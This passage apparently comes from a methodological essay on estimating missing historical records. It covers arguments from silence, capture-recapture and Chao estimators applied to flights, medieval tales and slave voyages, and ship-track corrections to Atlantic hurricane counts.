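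Copying has a similar effect. Helle notes that Icelandic annals took most of their entries on Norwegian history up to about 1280 from older works, mainly the kings' sagas. Where the saga survives, the copied entries have no independent value. If ten annals omit a fire because their common source omitted it, the ten omissions count as only one.

The researcher should group sources that share an archive, a censor or an original author, and estimate the chance that no source in each group would record the event. The researcher can reasonably multiply only these group estimates together.

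### How far historians can rely on silence

Philosophers have long been uneasy about where the probabilities come from. According to Milstead, John Lange asked in *The Argument from Silence* (1966) whether the argument could take a logically valid form, and concluded that it needed a probabilistic one. But he thought the probabilities might be impossible to determine, because a historical event may be the only one of its type, so historians would have to "rely on their hunches".

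Milstead responds by trying a range of values, from the strongest to the weakest that anyone could reasonably grant. Lange's problem is also less severe for a record series than for a unique event, because there are usually many similar achievements from the same period, and the researcher can count how many of them a source reported.

McGrew also worried about hindsight. Eusebius wrote a biography of the emperor Constantine that omits the deaths of the emperor's wife and son. It is easy to guess why, since a Christian writer would have struggled to justify their murders. But a reader who didn't know about the omission would have expected the book to cover the subject. *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence* quotes McGrew as saying, "Hindsight alters our expectations." A researcher should write down an estimate of d before searching, because it is easy to think of excuses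 for a silence afterwards.

Some historians have misjudged Marco Polo because they were too sure of what a witness would have mentioned. According to the 2022 post, a small minority doubt that he ever went to China, partly because he never mentions the Great Wall. The post cites Hans Ulrich Vogel's *Marco Polo Was in China* (2012) for evidence that he did, including his accurate details of taxes and salt production. Although the post says that much of the wall already existed, most of what survives today dates from the Ming dynasty, which began more than forty years after Polo's death, so he may have had much less to notice than the doubters assumed.

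Cases like this don't justify the post's general conclusion that historians should put little trust in arguments from silence. The post lists events that authors omitted but doesn't count the events that the same authors did report, so its examples can't show how often a silence is misleading.

Most of the examples also concern just one or two authors. The surviving works of Josephus and Philo don't describe the emperor Claudius expelling the Jews from Rome, but Suetonius and the Book of Acts mention it. Pliny the Younger's letters about the eruption of Vesuvius don't mention the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum, but excavators found the cities. A search of every kind of evidence would have found these events. But an event that left no evidence could never appear on the list, so the examples can't show that wide searches are reliable either.

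Medieval Bergen provides a better test because its fires left burnt layers in the ground whether or not anyone wrote about them. The town's own archives are lost, and Helle urges caution in interpreting gaps in the surviving sources. But he thinks writers would probably have recorded any extensive fire from 1217 onwards, when a detailed saga begins its coverage of King Håkon Håkonsson's reign. When Helle wrote in 1998, archaeologists had identified no extensive medieval fire from 1248 onwards that the written sources omitted. For that period, the lack of a written record therefore appears to be reliable evidence that no large fire occurred. Helle thinks several small fires may have gone unrecorded.

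The test isn't fully independent, because the excavators first dated the burnt layers by matching them to recorded fires, counting back from one in 1702. That could have hidden some errors, but an extra layer would still have stood out, as one did among the earlier layers.

The 2022 post dates this extra fire to around 1225–30, says the annals missed it, and treats it as a clear failure of the argument from silence. *Medieval fires in Bergen* leaves the matter unresolved. The archaeologist Rory Dunlop finds support for an unrecorded fire around 1230, but another archaeologist, Gitte Hansen, dates the extra layer at the main site to about 1120 or somewhat later, before anyone wrote about the town regularly. If she is right, there is little reason to expect a written record of the fire.

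Supporters of the later date had argued that King Håkon's saga would have left out any fire that happened while the king was absent. Helle checked the saga and found that Håkon had spent considerable periods in Bergen in every year from 1225 to 1230, including three winters. He still doesn't rule out a fire in those years, but he asks for particularly strong archaeological evidence. This is consistent with the odds formula, because when d is high, the saga's silence makes a fire unlikely and it takes good evidence to make it likely again.

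A source's silence can also help expose a false report. A single late annal records a fire in Bergen in 1194, but Sverre's saga, which describes events in and around the town that year in detail, mentions none. The late annal's wording is identical to an older annal's entry for the great fire of 1198. Helle suggests that the compiler had two entries for the 1198 fire and put one of them under the wrong year.

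### Searching for a missing record

The search should begin with a list of every kind of object that could hold the record. A researcher who thinks only of crewed balloons will overlook those that carried only instruments. For any kind left off the list, d is close to zero, however thoroughly the researcher searches the others. Each kind also needs its own list of likely sources, because the people who launched weather balloons published in different places from the people who tested guns.

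Most of the effort should go into the period just before the jump, using later documents as well as those written at the time. Memoirs, obituaries, patent disputes and official histories often describe work from decades earlier, and some appeared after the reasons for secrecy had gone.

Later claims to be the "first" or the "highest" are especially useful. If a manufacturer announced in 1910 that its machine was the first to pass 300 units, a rival who had reached 400 in 1905 would have had good reason to object. If the rival was free to speak, the lack of any objection in the trade press is more informative than the manufacturer's claim. A qualified claim, such as "the highest since 1905" or "the highest by a private builder", suggests that somebody else had done better.

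The researcher then needs to know how good the search was, and can estimate this with a known-item test. They take an independent list of similar achievements, run the same search without using the list to guide it, and count how many of the listed achievements turn up. If the search finds 18 out of 20, the estimate of d is 0.9.

Twenty items is a small sample. A search with a true success rate of 72% would find at least 18 of them about one time in twenty. With a 72% success rate, an empty search would reduce a 30% probability to about 11%, instead of the 4% implied by a d of 0.9.

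The list also has to be independent of the researcher's sources. If its compiler used the same newspapers as the researcher, the search will find nearly everything on it, even if those newspapers missed most of what happened.

A list drawn from other documents tests only the last steps of the chain, because an achievement that left no surviving public document can't be on it. If half of all comparable achievements left such a document and the search finds 90% of those, d is only 0.45. Physical evidence can test more of the chain. For example, Bergen's burnt layers can reveal a fire that nobody recorded or one whose records were later lost.

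Known-item tests usually overstate how well a search finds obscure achievements. Items on a list tend to be famous, well indexed and reported in many places, whereas a missing record is already absent from the usual lists. Suppose 12 of the 20 items are famous and 8 are obscure, and the search finds all 12 famous items but only 4 of the obscure ones. Using the overall score of 80% would reduce a 30% probability of a missing record to about 8%, while using the 50% score for obscure items would reduce it only to about 18%.

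Even the lower score may be too high, because whoever compiled the list knew of the obscure items. But an achievement that contemporaries recognised as a record would probably have attracted more attention than an ordinary one. The best test items are therefore achievements that came close to the record in their day but that few later writers mention. If the search misses half of those, the researcher should look further before treating an empty result as strong evidence that the jump was real.

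## Estimating how many entries are missing from overlapping lists

With a few more assumptions, a known-item test can also estimate how many achievements both the search and the independent list missed.

The method, known as capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then take a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to check how complete disease registries are, as *Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* explains. With historical records, each list takes the place of a catch.

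### Two lists

Suppose two historians independently list the high-altitude flights of the same period. List A has 40 flights and list B has 30. They share 24, so together they contain 46 different flights.

List A includes 24 of the 30 flights on list B, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all the flights that took place, there were 40/0.8 = 50 flights, and 4 of them are on neither list. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries:

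N = n1 × n2 / m

Multiplying the 16 flights found only on A by the 6 found only on B, then dividing by the 24 on both, also gives 4 missing flights. When two independent lists overlap heavily, few entries are unique to either, so few can be missing from both. If lists of the same lengths had shared only 12 flights, the estimate would have been 100 flights in total, with 42 missing.

The Lincoln-Petersen formula tends to give too high a total for short lists, and it fails completely if the lists share nothing, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's version corrects for this:

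N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In the example, the estimated total is 41 × 31/25 − 1, or about 49.8, so about 4 flights are missing and the combined list is about 92% complete. Some papers, such as *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, omit the final −1 from the formula. This raises the estimate by one, a noticeable error when only four entries are missing.

The estimate is also uncertain because the overlap depends partly on luck. The usual variance formula is:

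(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The standard error here is about 2.7 flights, and the 95% interval is roughly 44 to 55 flights in total. Since 46 are already known, anywhere from none to about nine could be missing.

### Copied, famous and mismatched entries

The interval accounts for chance but not for mistaken assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for using the method. Both lists must cover the same clearly defined population, the researcher must be able to match entries reliably, neither list may rely on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on each list. The last condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because if the lists are independent, only one of them needs to give every case the same chance. Lists of technical achievements can easily fail to meet all four conditions.

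Copying is probably the most common problem. Suppose the compiler of list B found 15 flights independently, 9 of which were on list A, and then copied another 15 from list A. The lists still share 24 flights, but only the 15 found independently can be used to estimate how complete list A is. List A has 9 of those, or 60% rather than 80%. Chapman's formula now gives about 65 flights in total, so an estimated 19 are missing instead of 4.

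Shared mistakes can reveal copying that compilers don't admit to. Scholars of medieval texts look for shared errors to work out which manuscripts descend from a common ancestor. Similarly, if two lists give the same wrong date for a flight, one was probably copied from the other or both drew on the same source.

Famous entries tend to appear on both lists, which makes a dataset look more complete than it is even when nobody has copied anything. Suppose 16 of the 24 shared flights were so famous that any historian would have listed them. Without them, list A has 24 flights, list B has 14, and they share 8. Chapman's formula then estimates about 41 obscure flights, 11 of which are missing from both lists. Ideally, the researcher would divide the entries into famous and obscure ones, or into balloons, aircraft and guns, and make a separate estimate for each group.

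Other errors make the estimate of missing entries too high. If the researcher fails to match three of the shared flights because the lists spell the pilots' names differently, the apparent overlap falls to 21 and the estimate rises from 4 missing flights to about 8. The estimate is also too high when the lists were designed to cover different things. A list of French flights and a list of German flights may share almost nothing even if both are complete.

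*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that testing whether lists are independent takes at least three of them. The third list, C, helps because it includes some entries that are on neither A nor B. Among the entries on C, a researcher can check whether those on A are more likely to be on B than those not on A. If they are, A and B probably share a source or a preference for famous flights. This check could still miss a source that all three lists share.

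### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimator that suits several lists and doesn't require every entry to be equally easy to find. It uses only the number of entries seen once, f1, and the number seen exactly twice, f2. The estimated minimum number of unseen entries is:

f0 = f1² / (2 × f2)

To see why this works, suppose that sources mention each achievement at random, λ times on average. The number of achievements mentioned once (f1) is then λ times the number never mentioned, and the number mentioned twice (f2) is λ/2 times f1. So λ equals 2 × f2/f1, and dividing f1 by λ gives the number never mentioned.

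An achievement mentioned only once nearly went unrecorded, and if there are many like it, others probably did go unrecorded. This calculation leaves out achievements mentioned twenty times, because they are easy to find and so are a poor guide to the obscure ones.

If some achievements are more famous than others, the formula underestimates how many are missing. Achievements mentioned twice tend to be better known than those never mentioned, so the calculated λ is too high for the unmentioned ones. Chao's estimate is therefore a lower bound, though it is nearly accurate if the unmentioned achievements are about as hard to find as those mentioned once.

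A list can include each entry only once, so the formula for t lists has an extra factor of (t − 1)/t. Suppose five lists contain 60 different flights, with 18 on one list only, 12 on exactly two and 30 on three or more. At least 0.8 × 18²/24, or about 11, are missing. If 6 flights instead of 18 were on one list only, the minimum would be about 1.

An invented or wrongly dated flight will usually appear on only one list, so such mistakes can easily distort this result. If 6 of the 18 single-list flights never happened, the minimum falls from 11 to about 5. The researcher should therefore check the single-list entries before using the formula.

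The bound also assumes the lists are about equally thorough. For the original lists of 40 and 30 flights, it gives about 5 missing flights, slightly more than Chapman's 4, because list B is shorter than list A. Researchers can compare the two methods, as *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* does for laboratory results and official disease notifications.

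The same reasoning applies to a writer's vocabulary. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports that Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Chao's formula gives an estimate of at least 23,800 more words that he knew but didn't use.

### Medieval stories

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, used Chao's method to estimate how many medieval tales of heroes and knights have disappeared. They treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. Their data covered 799 stories in six languages, preserved in 3,648 manuscripts. One manuscript survives for 326 of the stories and two for 143, so at least 326²/(2 × 143), or about 372, are missing. That implies an original total of at least about 1,170.

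To estimate the number of lost manuscripts, they calculated how many more manuscripts someone would have to sample to find every missing story at least once. This gave an original total of about 40,600. The table shows their estimates of how much survives, with 95% intervals.

| Language | Known stories | Stories surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 49.2% (33.9–66.6) | 7.5% (4.0–14.0) |
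| English | 69 | 38.6% (22.9–57.0) | 4.9% (2.4–8.7) |
| French | 222 | 53.5% (43.1–64.2) | 5.4% (3.8–7.4) |
| German | 128 | 79.0% (64.8–91.8) | 14.5% (8.6–25.5) |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77.3% (63.2–90.5) | 16.9% (10.2–28.6) |
| Irish | 188 | 81.0% (70.3–91.1) | 19.2% (11.9–31.0) |
| All six | 799 | 68.3% (63.2–73.5) | 9.0% (7.5–10.7) |

The manuscript figure agrees fairly well with separate evidence. Historians who checked which books in medieval library catalogues still exist had estimated that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts survive. That estimate has its own problems, because the catalogues came from well-protected collections and often left out cheaper books.

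The estimates for individual languages are much less certain, and they depend on what belongs in the dataset. English has the lowest estimated survival rate, partly because 42 of its 69 known stories each survive in only one manuscript. But many people in medieval England read stories in Anglo-Norman, a form of French. When Kestemont and colleagues added those stories, the estimate rose from 38.6% to 51.6%.

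Kestemont and colleagues suggest that Irish and Icelandic stories survived well partly because manuscripts were spread evenly among the stories. Many French stories had few copies, so they were easier to lose completely. Kestemont and colleagues compare this evenness with that of species on islands. Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* points out that most stories from mainland Germany also survived, and quotes an outside modeller who thinks more work is needed to see how far the comparison holds.

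The estimated survival rate also depends on the method. Kestemont and colleagues tried three methods besides Chao's, and none gave a higher survival rate for any language. For French, the three gave rates from 37% to 51%, compared with 53.5% for Chao's. We would expect this if Chao's method gives only the minimum number missing.

Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, raise the more fundamental objection that the species method treats manuscripts from different centuries as equivalent and does not account for scribes making new copies while old ones disappeared. They therefore simulated this process, starting each story as one manuscript and giving every manuscript some chance of being copied and some chance of being lost at each step. Copying stopped after 250 years, but losses continued for another 250.

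They then looked for copying and loss rates that reproduced features of the real French manuscripts, such as the typical number of surviving copies and the time between the oldest and youngest copy. The best matches implied that only about 1% of the manuscripts survive, but 40–50% of the stories do, which is fairly close to the earlier figure of 53.5%. When they applied Chao's method to the simulated survivors, it overestimated the share of surviving stories by a factor of two.

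This shows that the lower bound can be far below the true value, but the French estimate isn't necessarily wrong by the same factor. In the simulation, many stories had almost no chance of surviving in any copy, which makes Chao's method perform badly. The real data differ in that a few stories survive in very many manuscripts. Camps and colleagues think this explains why the two methods nearly agree about the real stories. Popular Science's *60% of medieval knight tales lost to time* covers the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 and puts the losses at up to 60% of stories and over 95% of manuscripts.

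Other researchers have extended the approach. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies it to Gregorian chant, using the Cantus database, and Turbil's *Compter les absents* (2026) adapts it to printed books, using French romances from 1474 to 1700.

These methods can also help a researcher decide when to stop searching, as the title of the chant paper suggests. The number of items seen only once, divided by the total number of sightings, estimates the chance that the next sighting will be something new. For the medieval stories, this is 326/3,648, so about one in eleven newly discovered manuscripts would contain an unknown story if they resembled the known ones. If almost every new source repeats known entries, more sources of the same kind will add few new ones.

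### Slave voyages

Another way to estimate how many entries are missing is to compare a dataset with a separately estimated total. SlaveVoyages (2008), the essay accompanying a database of about 36,000 transatlantic slave voyages, starts from an estimate that 12.52 million captives left Africa. Dividing that by an average of 304 captives per voyage gives 41,190 voyages. Without the 633 recorded voyages that never reached Africa, the database has some trace of about 85% of that total, which leaves roughly 5,800 voyages unrecorded.

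The result is only as accurate as the estimate of captives. If 15.4 million people left Africa, as a higher estimate suggests, the database covers only about two-thirds of the voyages. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because researchers produce these estimates by adding assumptions to the voyage data, as Eltis and Lachance (2010) explain in *Estimates of the Size and Direction of Transatlantic Slave Trade*.

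The number of sources per voyage provides a rough check on the figure of 5,800 missing voyages. According to SlaveVoyages, perhaps one in six voyages rests on a single historical record and 60% have three or more sources, which leaves about 23% with exactly two. From these shares, Chao's formula gives a minimum of about 2,100 missing voyages. This is consistent with 5,800, but the minimum can be well below the true number when some voyages are much harder to trace than others.

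Coverage of the British trade is much better, probably above 95%. Of the 8,000 British slaving voyages in Lloyd's List, a shipping gazette, only 350 were new to the dataset. Portuguese voyages in the South Atlantic have fewer sources because winds and currents kept those ships away from foreign ports, where officials might have recorded them. A single completeness figure for the whole trade therefore hides large differences between its branches. Lists of altitude records may have the same problem if balloonists published their results and gunners did not.

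Manning and Liu (2020), in *Research Note on Captive Atlantic Flows*, distinguish voyages that left no surviving record from known voyages with missing details, and estimate only the missing details. Known voyages often lack a figure for the number of captives. Similarly, an altitude dataset may include a rocket launch but not the height the rocket reached. Comparing lists of launches won't reveal this kind of gap, even though the launch could have set a record.

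### From missing entries to a missing record

None of these methods can count achievements that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as perfectly kept military secrets. If the first example had included another 50 secret flights, the two lists would still share 24 entries and Chapman's formula would still give a total of about 50. The estimate of 4 missing flights therefore covers only flights that the historians could have found. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) makes the related point that nobody can know a lost item existed if no outside record mentions it.

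Most missing entries were below the record at the time, so leaving them out does not change the series. Similarly, about 91% of the medieval manuscripts have been lost, but only 32% of the stories, because most of the lost manuscripts contained stories that survive elsewhere.

To see whether a missing entry might fill the gap before a jump, suppose that the combined list of 46 flights ends with the new record. Arranged by height, the 46 flights divide the scale into 47 intervals, one of which lies between the old record and the new one. If missing flights are similar to known ones, each is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals. The chance that at least one is in the gap then works out as:

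missing entries / (known entries + missing entries)

With 4 missing flights, the chance is 4/50, or 8%. If half of list B came from list A, 19 flights are missing and the chance is about 29%.

These figures will often be too high, because a flight that beat the record would have attracted more attention than most, and one that barely beat it would hardly change the jump. They will be too low if the best flights were the most likely to go unreported, for example because the military kept them secret. If there are enough entries, the researcher can repeat the overlap calculation using only flights close to the record in the years just before the jump.

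The resulting probability can be used in the odds formula for an empty search, which would otherwise require a guess. If the probability is 8% and a further search that would have found the flight 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1%. This works only if the search uses sources that neither historian has checked.

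## Correcting for periods when fewer events were recorded

The overlap methods estimate completeness for a whole period, but completeness usually improves within it, which is enough to make a count rise.

*On the incompleteness of the historical record of North Atlantic tropical cyclones* (2008) estimates the probability that a storm was recorded at 0.72 for 1870 and 1.0 for 1964. That improvement alone would have raised the recorded count by 39%. Dividing each year's count by that year's probability would remove this false rise.

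The hard part is estimating what share of a year's events were recorded when nobody knows what was missed. Researchers can calculate which events observers would have missed if they know where the observers were and how close an event had to be for them to notice it. Research on Atlantic hurricanes shows how this works and how much it can change a trend.

### The argument from landfalls

The US hurricane database goes back to 1851, and its storm counts rise steeply. In *Heightened tropical cyclone activity in the North Atlantic*, Holland and Webster (2007) describe three fairly stable periods over the past century, separated by sharp transitions, with 50% more storms in each period than in the one before.

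But many storms spend much of their lives over open ocean, and some never reach land. Landsea explains in *How many tropical cyclones have there been each year* that the database therefore lacks many storms from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Aircraft began systematic patrols in 1944 but covered only about half of the Atlantic. Satellites have covered all of it since 1966.

Christopher Landsea, a scientist at the US National Hurricane Center, used landfalls to estimate how many storms were missing from the record. In 1933, 19 of the 21 recorded storms struck land, compared with 17 of 28 in 2005. On average, the share fell from 75% in 1900–1965 to about 59% in 1966–2006. If the true share was always 59%, a typical early year with eight recorded storms, six of which struck land, really had about ten storms (6/0.59). Landsea concluded that about 2.2 storms a year were missing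 before 1966, and that better monitoring explained most or all of the increase in recorded storms.

His critics, Holland among them, replied that the share of storms striking land varies, because storms had tended to form further east over time and climate patterns such as El Niño affect their paths. If a larger share struck land in the early twentieth century, fewer storms are missing from the record. The critics also pointed out that counts rose sharply in the 1930s and 1990s, when they knew of no change in how people observed storms. Michael Mann and two colleagues estimated that records back to 1870 miss at most about one storm a year on average, according to Mongabay's *Historical records of Atlantic hurricanes are accurate says study* (2007).

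Landsea's own correction still leaves some increase. Other researchers fitted a straight line to his corrected counts from 1900 to 2006 and found that the annual number of storms rose by 2.9 per century, a trend that was significant on two of their three tests.

### Passing modern storms through old shipping routes

Those researchers had a more direct way of estimating the undercount. Vecchi and Knutson (2008), in *On Estimates of Historical North Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, worked out which modern storms the ships of an earlier year would have missed. The method has five steps:

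1. Take the track of every storm from 1966 to 2006 and calculate its position every two hours.
2. Choose an earlier year, such as 1880, and place the modern storms among the ships that logged their positions that year, matching the calendar dates.
3. Give each storm a plausible size by drawing the radius of its gale-force winds at random from a distribution based on measured storms. For storms below hurricane strength, the median radius is about 136 km.
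4. Count the storm as detected if its gales reached land or if ships came within them on two separate occasions, in either case south of 40°N.
5. Repeat this with 50 random sizes and 13 different dates, up to 30 days before or after the real one, so that the result doesn't depend on where a few ships happened to be on one day.

With 41 modern seasons, this gives 26,650 simulated seasons for each early year. The average number of undetected storms per simulated season is the correction for that year.

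The correction is about 3.4 storms a year around 1880 and falls to about a quarter of a storm a year in the 1950s and 1960s. The decline is uneven because both world wars disrupted shipping and left gaps in the logs. Ship records also show little traffic in several areas where storms are common before the Panama Canal opened in 1914. A correction that assumes steady improvement would miss these changes, and a researcher could mistake a post-war recovery in reporting for a jump in storms.

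In the uncorrected record, the number of storms per year rises by 3.8 per century from 1878 to 2006. The correction reduces this trend to 1.6, which is no longer statistically significant. If the series starts in 1900 instead, the corrected trend is 4.4 and still highly significant. It is steeper because the quiet years from 1910 to 1930 then fall near the beginning of the series. The trend from 1878 depends on high counts in the late nineteenth century, when the correction is least certain.

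### What the correction assumes

Vecchi and Knutson list nine assumptions and say which way each could bias the result. Four of them probably make the correction too small. For example, the method assumes that every storm that struck land was recorded, but a review of the records for 1911 to 1920 found four that were missing from the database. The method also assumes that crews didn't steer away from storms. But the correction would be too large if the database drew on many ships whose logs are missing from the collection used in the simulation.

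The most troublesome assumption is that past storms resembled modern ones in number and location, because it can hide a real trend. Suppose there are now 12 storms a year and the old ships would have missed a quarter of them. The correction then adds 3 storms to each early year. If the early years actually had 8 storms each, the ships recorded 6, and the corrected count is 9. The real increase of 4 storms a year appears as an increase of 3.

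Scaling up the recorded count avoids this error, since 6/0.75 gives the correct answer of 8. Vecchi and Knutson tried this too, but thought it less plausible because simulated seasons with more detected storms didn't tend to have more missed ones. The choice hardly mattered, as scaling gave a trend of 1.7 instead of 1.6.

Neither version allows for a change in where storms form. If storms used to stay further west, nearer to land and busy shipping routes, the old observers would have missed fewer of them than the simulation estimates. The objection to Landsea's assumption that a constant share of storms makes landfall therefore also applies here, though less directly.

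Some storms may also have passed close to ships without anyone recognising what they were. Landsea, Vecchi and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of Duration Thresholds on Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Counts*, traced much of the recorded increase to storms lasting less than two days, and thought better observation was probably the cause.

### Hurricanes

Vecchi and Knutson (2011), in *Estimating Annual Numbers of Atlantic Hurricanes Missing from the HURDAT Database*, applied the method to hurricanes, which have winds of at least 33 metres per second. They counted a hurricane as detected if its hurricane-force winds reached land, or if ships met it twice, at least once within those winds.

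Vecchi and Knutson estimated that about three hurricanes a year were missing at the start of the record in 1878. In the 1880s the correction is as much as half of the recorded count. It changes the trend from a significant rise of 1.4 hurricanes a year per century to a fall of 1.0 that isn't significant. The estimated number of missing hurricanes is nearly as high as the number of missing storms of all kinds, which seems odd because hurricanes are only some of the storms. They suggest that some of the missing hurricanes are in the database but listed as weaker storms, because no ship met their strongest winds. A missing record could likewise be in a dataset with too low a value.

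The correction also makes it less certain which year had the most hurricanes. In the database it is 2005, with 15, but Vecchi and Knutson can't rule out that 1878, 1880, 1886 or 1887 had as many.

Hurricanes that struck the United States are a useful comparison because coastal residents were more likely to notice them. The National Hurricane Center's *Number of hurricanes by Saffir-Simpson Category to strike the mainland U.S* lists 19 for both 1851–1860 and 2011–2020, though it describes the figures before 1901 as too low. When the correction is included, the correlation between five-year averages of US strikes and of the count for the whole Atlantic rises from 0.33 to 0.6. This supports the correction only modestly, because storms can become more common in the open ocean without striking the coast more often.

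### Major hurricanes since 1851

Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century*, extended the work to major hurricanes, which have winds of at least 50 metres per second. They used storms from 1972 to 2019 as the well-observed sample because forecasters could not reliably judge a storm's strength from earlier satellite pictures.

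A single ship or point on land within the strongest winds was enough to detect a major hurricane. But those winds usually cover a small area, with a median radius of about 30 km in the distribution that Vecchi and colleagues fitted to 243 observations. A ship could easily report a hurricane without coming close enough to learn that it was a major one.

The database shows about three times as many major hurricanes in recent decades as in the mid-nineteenth century. Vecchi and colleagues estimate that about one major hurricane a year is missing from it for most of the period before 1972. The table gives their fitted trends as percentage changes per century.

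| Period | Major hurricanes, recorded | Major hurricanes, corrected | All hurricanes, recorded | All hurricanes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1851–2019 | +105% | +21% | +28% | −8% |
| 1878–2019 | +82% | +7% | +30% | −5% |
| 1900–2019 | +103% | +11% | +64% | +21% |

All the recorded increases are statistically significant, but after correction none of the changes is significant at the usual 5% level. The corrected rise in major hurricanes since 1851 comes close (p = 0.055). Vecchi and colleagues suspect that this rise reflects remaining defects in the data, because it depends on the years before 1878, when the US Signal Corps began cataloguing Atlantic hurricanes systematically.

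The correction is much more reliable for long periods than for individual years. In any one year, the number of missing hurricanes could have been zero or several times the central estimate. Averaged over 15 years, the undercount is statistically significant for the whole period before the 1960s. Leaving out groups of modern years made little difference to the result, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual seasons.

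One increase clearly remains after correction. Major hurricanes have become more common since 1980, a period that satellites cover well, and the fitted trend implies that their number roughly doubled by 2019. Vecchi and colleagues describe this as a recovery from an unusually quiet period between the 1960s and 1980s. They say their results don't rule out an effect of greenhouse warming, because natural variation and air pollution may have masked it.

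The climate scientist Kerry Emanuel reached a different conclusion without using storm counts. In *Atlantic tropical cyclones downscaled from climate reanalyses show increasing activity* (2021), he simulated the storms that past climate conditions would have produced and, according to MIT News, found a real increase in North Atlantic hurricanes over 150 years. This method avoids the problem of missed storms, but reconstructions of past climate also rely on weather observations, which are scarcer for earlier periods.

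Sediment layers are another source that doesn't depend on ships. *Last millennium hurricane activity linked to endogenous climate variability* combines sediment records from 12 regions and finds that hurricanes since 1850 were most frequent in the middle and near the end of the twentieth century. This gives little support to the possibility, which the ship-track correction leaves open, that they were most frequent in the late nineteenth century.

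The corrected counts show that better observation could have produced nearly all of the recorded increase, so the increase is weak evidence that hurricanes became more common. Their frequency may still have changed over the period.

### Completeness by size and date

A single completeness figure for each period may not be enough, because completeness can also depend on the size of the event, as it does for volcanic eruptions. A very large eruption spreads ash so widely that geologists can find the layer thousands of years later. Rain may soon wash away the ash from a small one, which is then recorded only if somebody nearby wrote about it. A catalogue can therefore be nearly complete for large eruptions from a much earlier date than for small ones.

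An invented catalogue for one region illustrates this:

| Eruptions listed | 1600–1800 | 1800–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10 | 40 |
| Large | 4 | 4 |

If the later period is complete and the real rates were constant, the catalogue has only 25% of the moderate eruptions from 1600 to 1800 but shows no sign of missing any large ones. Combining the two sizes gives a completeness of 14/44, or 32%. Applying that figure to the large eruptions would raise their number from 4 to about 13, adding eight or nine that probably never happened.

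The large eruptions are hard to judge because there are so few of them. Even if half of them went unrecorded on average, the catalogue would still contain four or more about one time in seven.

Researchers often don't know when recording improved. To find the date, they can plot the running total of eruptions of each size against time. If eruptions happen at a constant rate and the same share of them is recorded throughout, the line is roughly straight. It becomes steeper when recording improves. Researchers can then try every possible date for the bend, fit one rate before it and another after it, and see which dates fit best. They should report a range of dates, because a few eruptions can move the best-fitting date by decades.

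A bend could also mean that eruptions really became more frequent. Missing records are the more likely explanation if the bend coincides with a known change, such as the arrival of settlers or newspapers, and the line for large eruptions stays straight. If eruptions of every size become more common at once, the researcher needs other evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

Bigger events aren't always better recorded, so the researcher has to consider what observers needed to detect. To classify a hurricane as major, they had to detect a small area of extreme wind, however large the storm around it.

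### Deletion tests

The ship-track method removes modern storms that earlier observers would have missed. A researcher can similarly take any well-recorded series, delete entries in the pattern in which older ones were probably lost, and check whether a false trend or jump appears.

*When Missing Data Can Change the Story* describes a recent example of such a test, run on records of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. Ground stations have monitored the ionosphere routinely since the mid-twentieth century, but broken instruments, power cuts and rejected readings leave months without data. The researchers took unusually complete records from four stations and created thousands of incomplete copies. In some copies, they removed the same months every year. In others, they removed different months at random each year, or varied both how many months were missing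 and which ones.

Losing one or two months of data a year usually had little effect, but errors rose sharply once six or more months were missing. Annual averages could then be wrong by 20–30%, which is more than the ionosphere's natural year-to-year variation. Some long-term trends almost vanished, and others changed direction. The results support a common rule in the field of calculating an annual average only from at least eight months of data.

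Across all the combinations of missing months, overestimates and underestimates tended to cancel out. Errors don't cancel this way in a record series, because a missing entry can make the best known value too low but never too high.

Suppose a well-documented series rises by 2 units a year until it reaches 120 units in 1910, then gains 10 units in each of the next four years. At the fixed prior rate of 2 units a year, each new record is a jump of 10/2 − 1, or four years. Without the records for 1911, 1912 and 1913, the series goes straight from 120 units in 1910 to 160 in 1914, a jump of 40/2 − 4, or 16 years.

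Losing two neighbouring records is enough to create a false jump of more than ten years. If each of the three records has a 50% chance of being lost, independently of the others, this happens in three of the eight combinations, or 37.5% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, it happens about 7% of the time. If all three were in one archive with a 50% chance of burning down, the chance of a false jump is 50%. The deletions therefore have to reproduce how records were lost together as well as how many were lost.

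A series that always gains 2 units a year would pass any deletion test. Deleting entries makes the steps bigger but also lengthens the time between them, so the jump is still zero. Gaps create false jumps by merging several smaller bursts of progress, so the most useful series for a deletion test has bursts like those that might have occurred in the poorly documented period.

### Using these methods for technical records

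These methods suit technical records when there were many similar events and the researcher knows who was observing them. Balloon ascents are a good candidate if there are hundreds of them and the newspapers that usually reported them survive. The researcher could take a well-documented decade, estimate what share of its ascents an earlier decade's newspapers would have covered, and use that share to correct the earlier count.

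Records of technology are harder to correct than records of storms, because people keep improving technology. A modern aircraft flies much higher than one from 1910 and attracts different attention, so modern flights aren't a fair sample of early ones. It is safer to use the years closest to the gap and to compare flights by how close they came to the altitude record at the time, rather than by their height in metres.

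A corrected count also doesn't show whether any of the missing events beat the record. To estimate that, the researcher would have to keep the simulated events that went undetected and count how often one of them beat the record.

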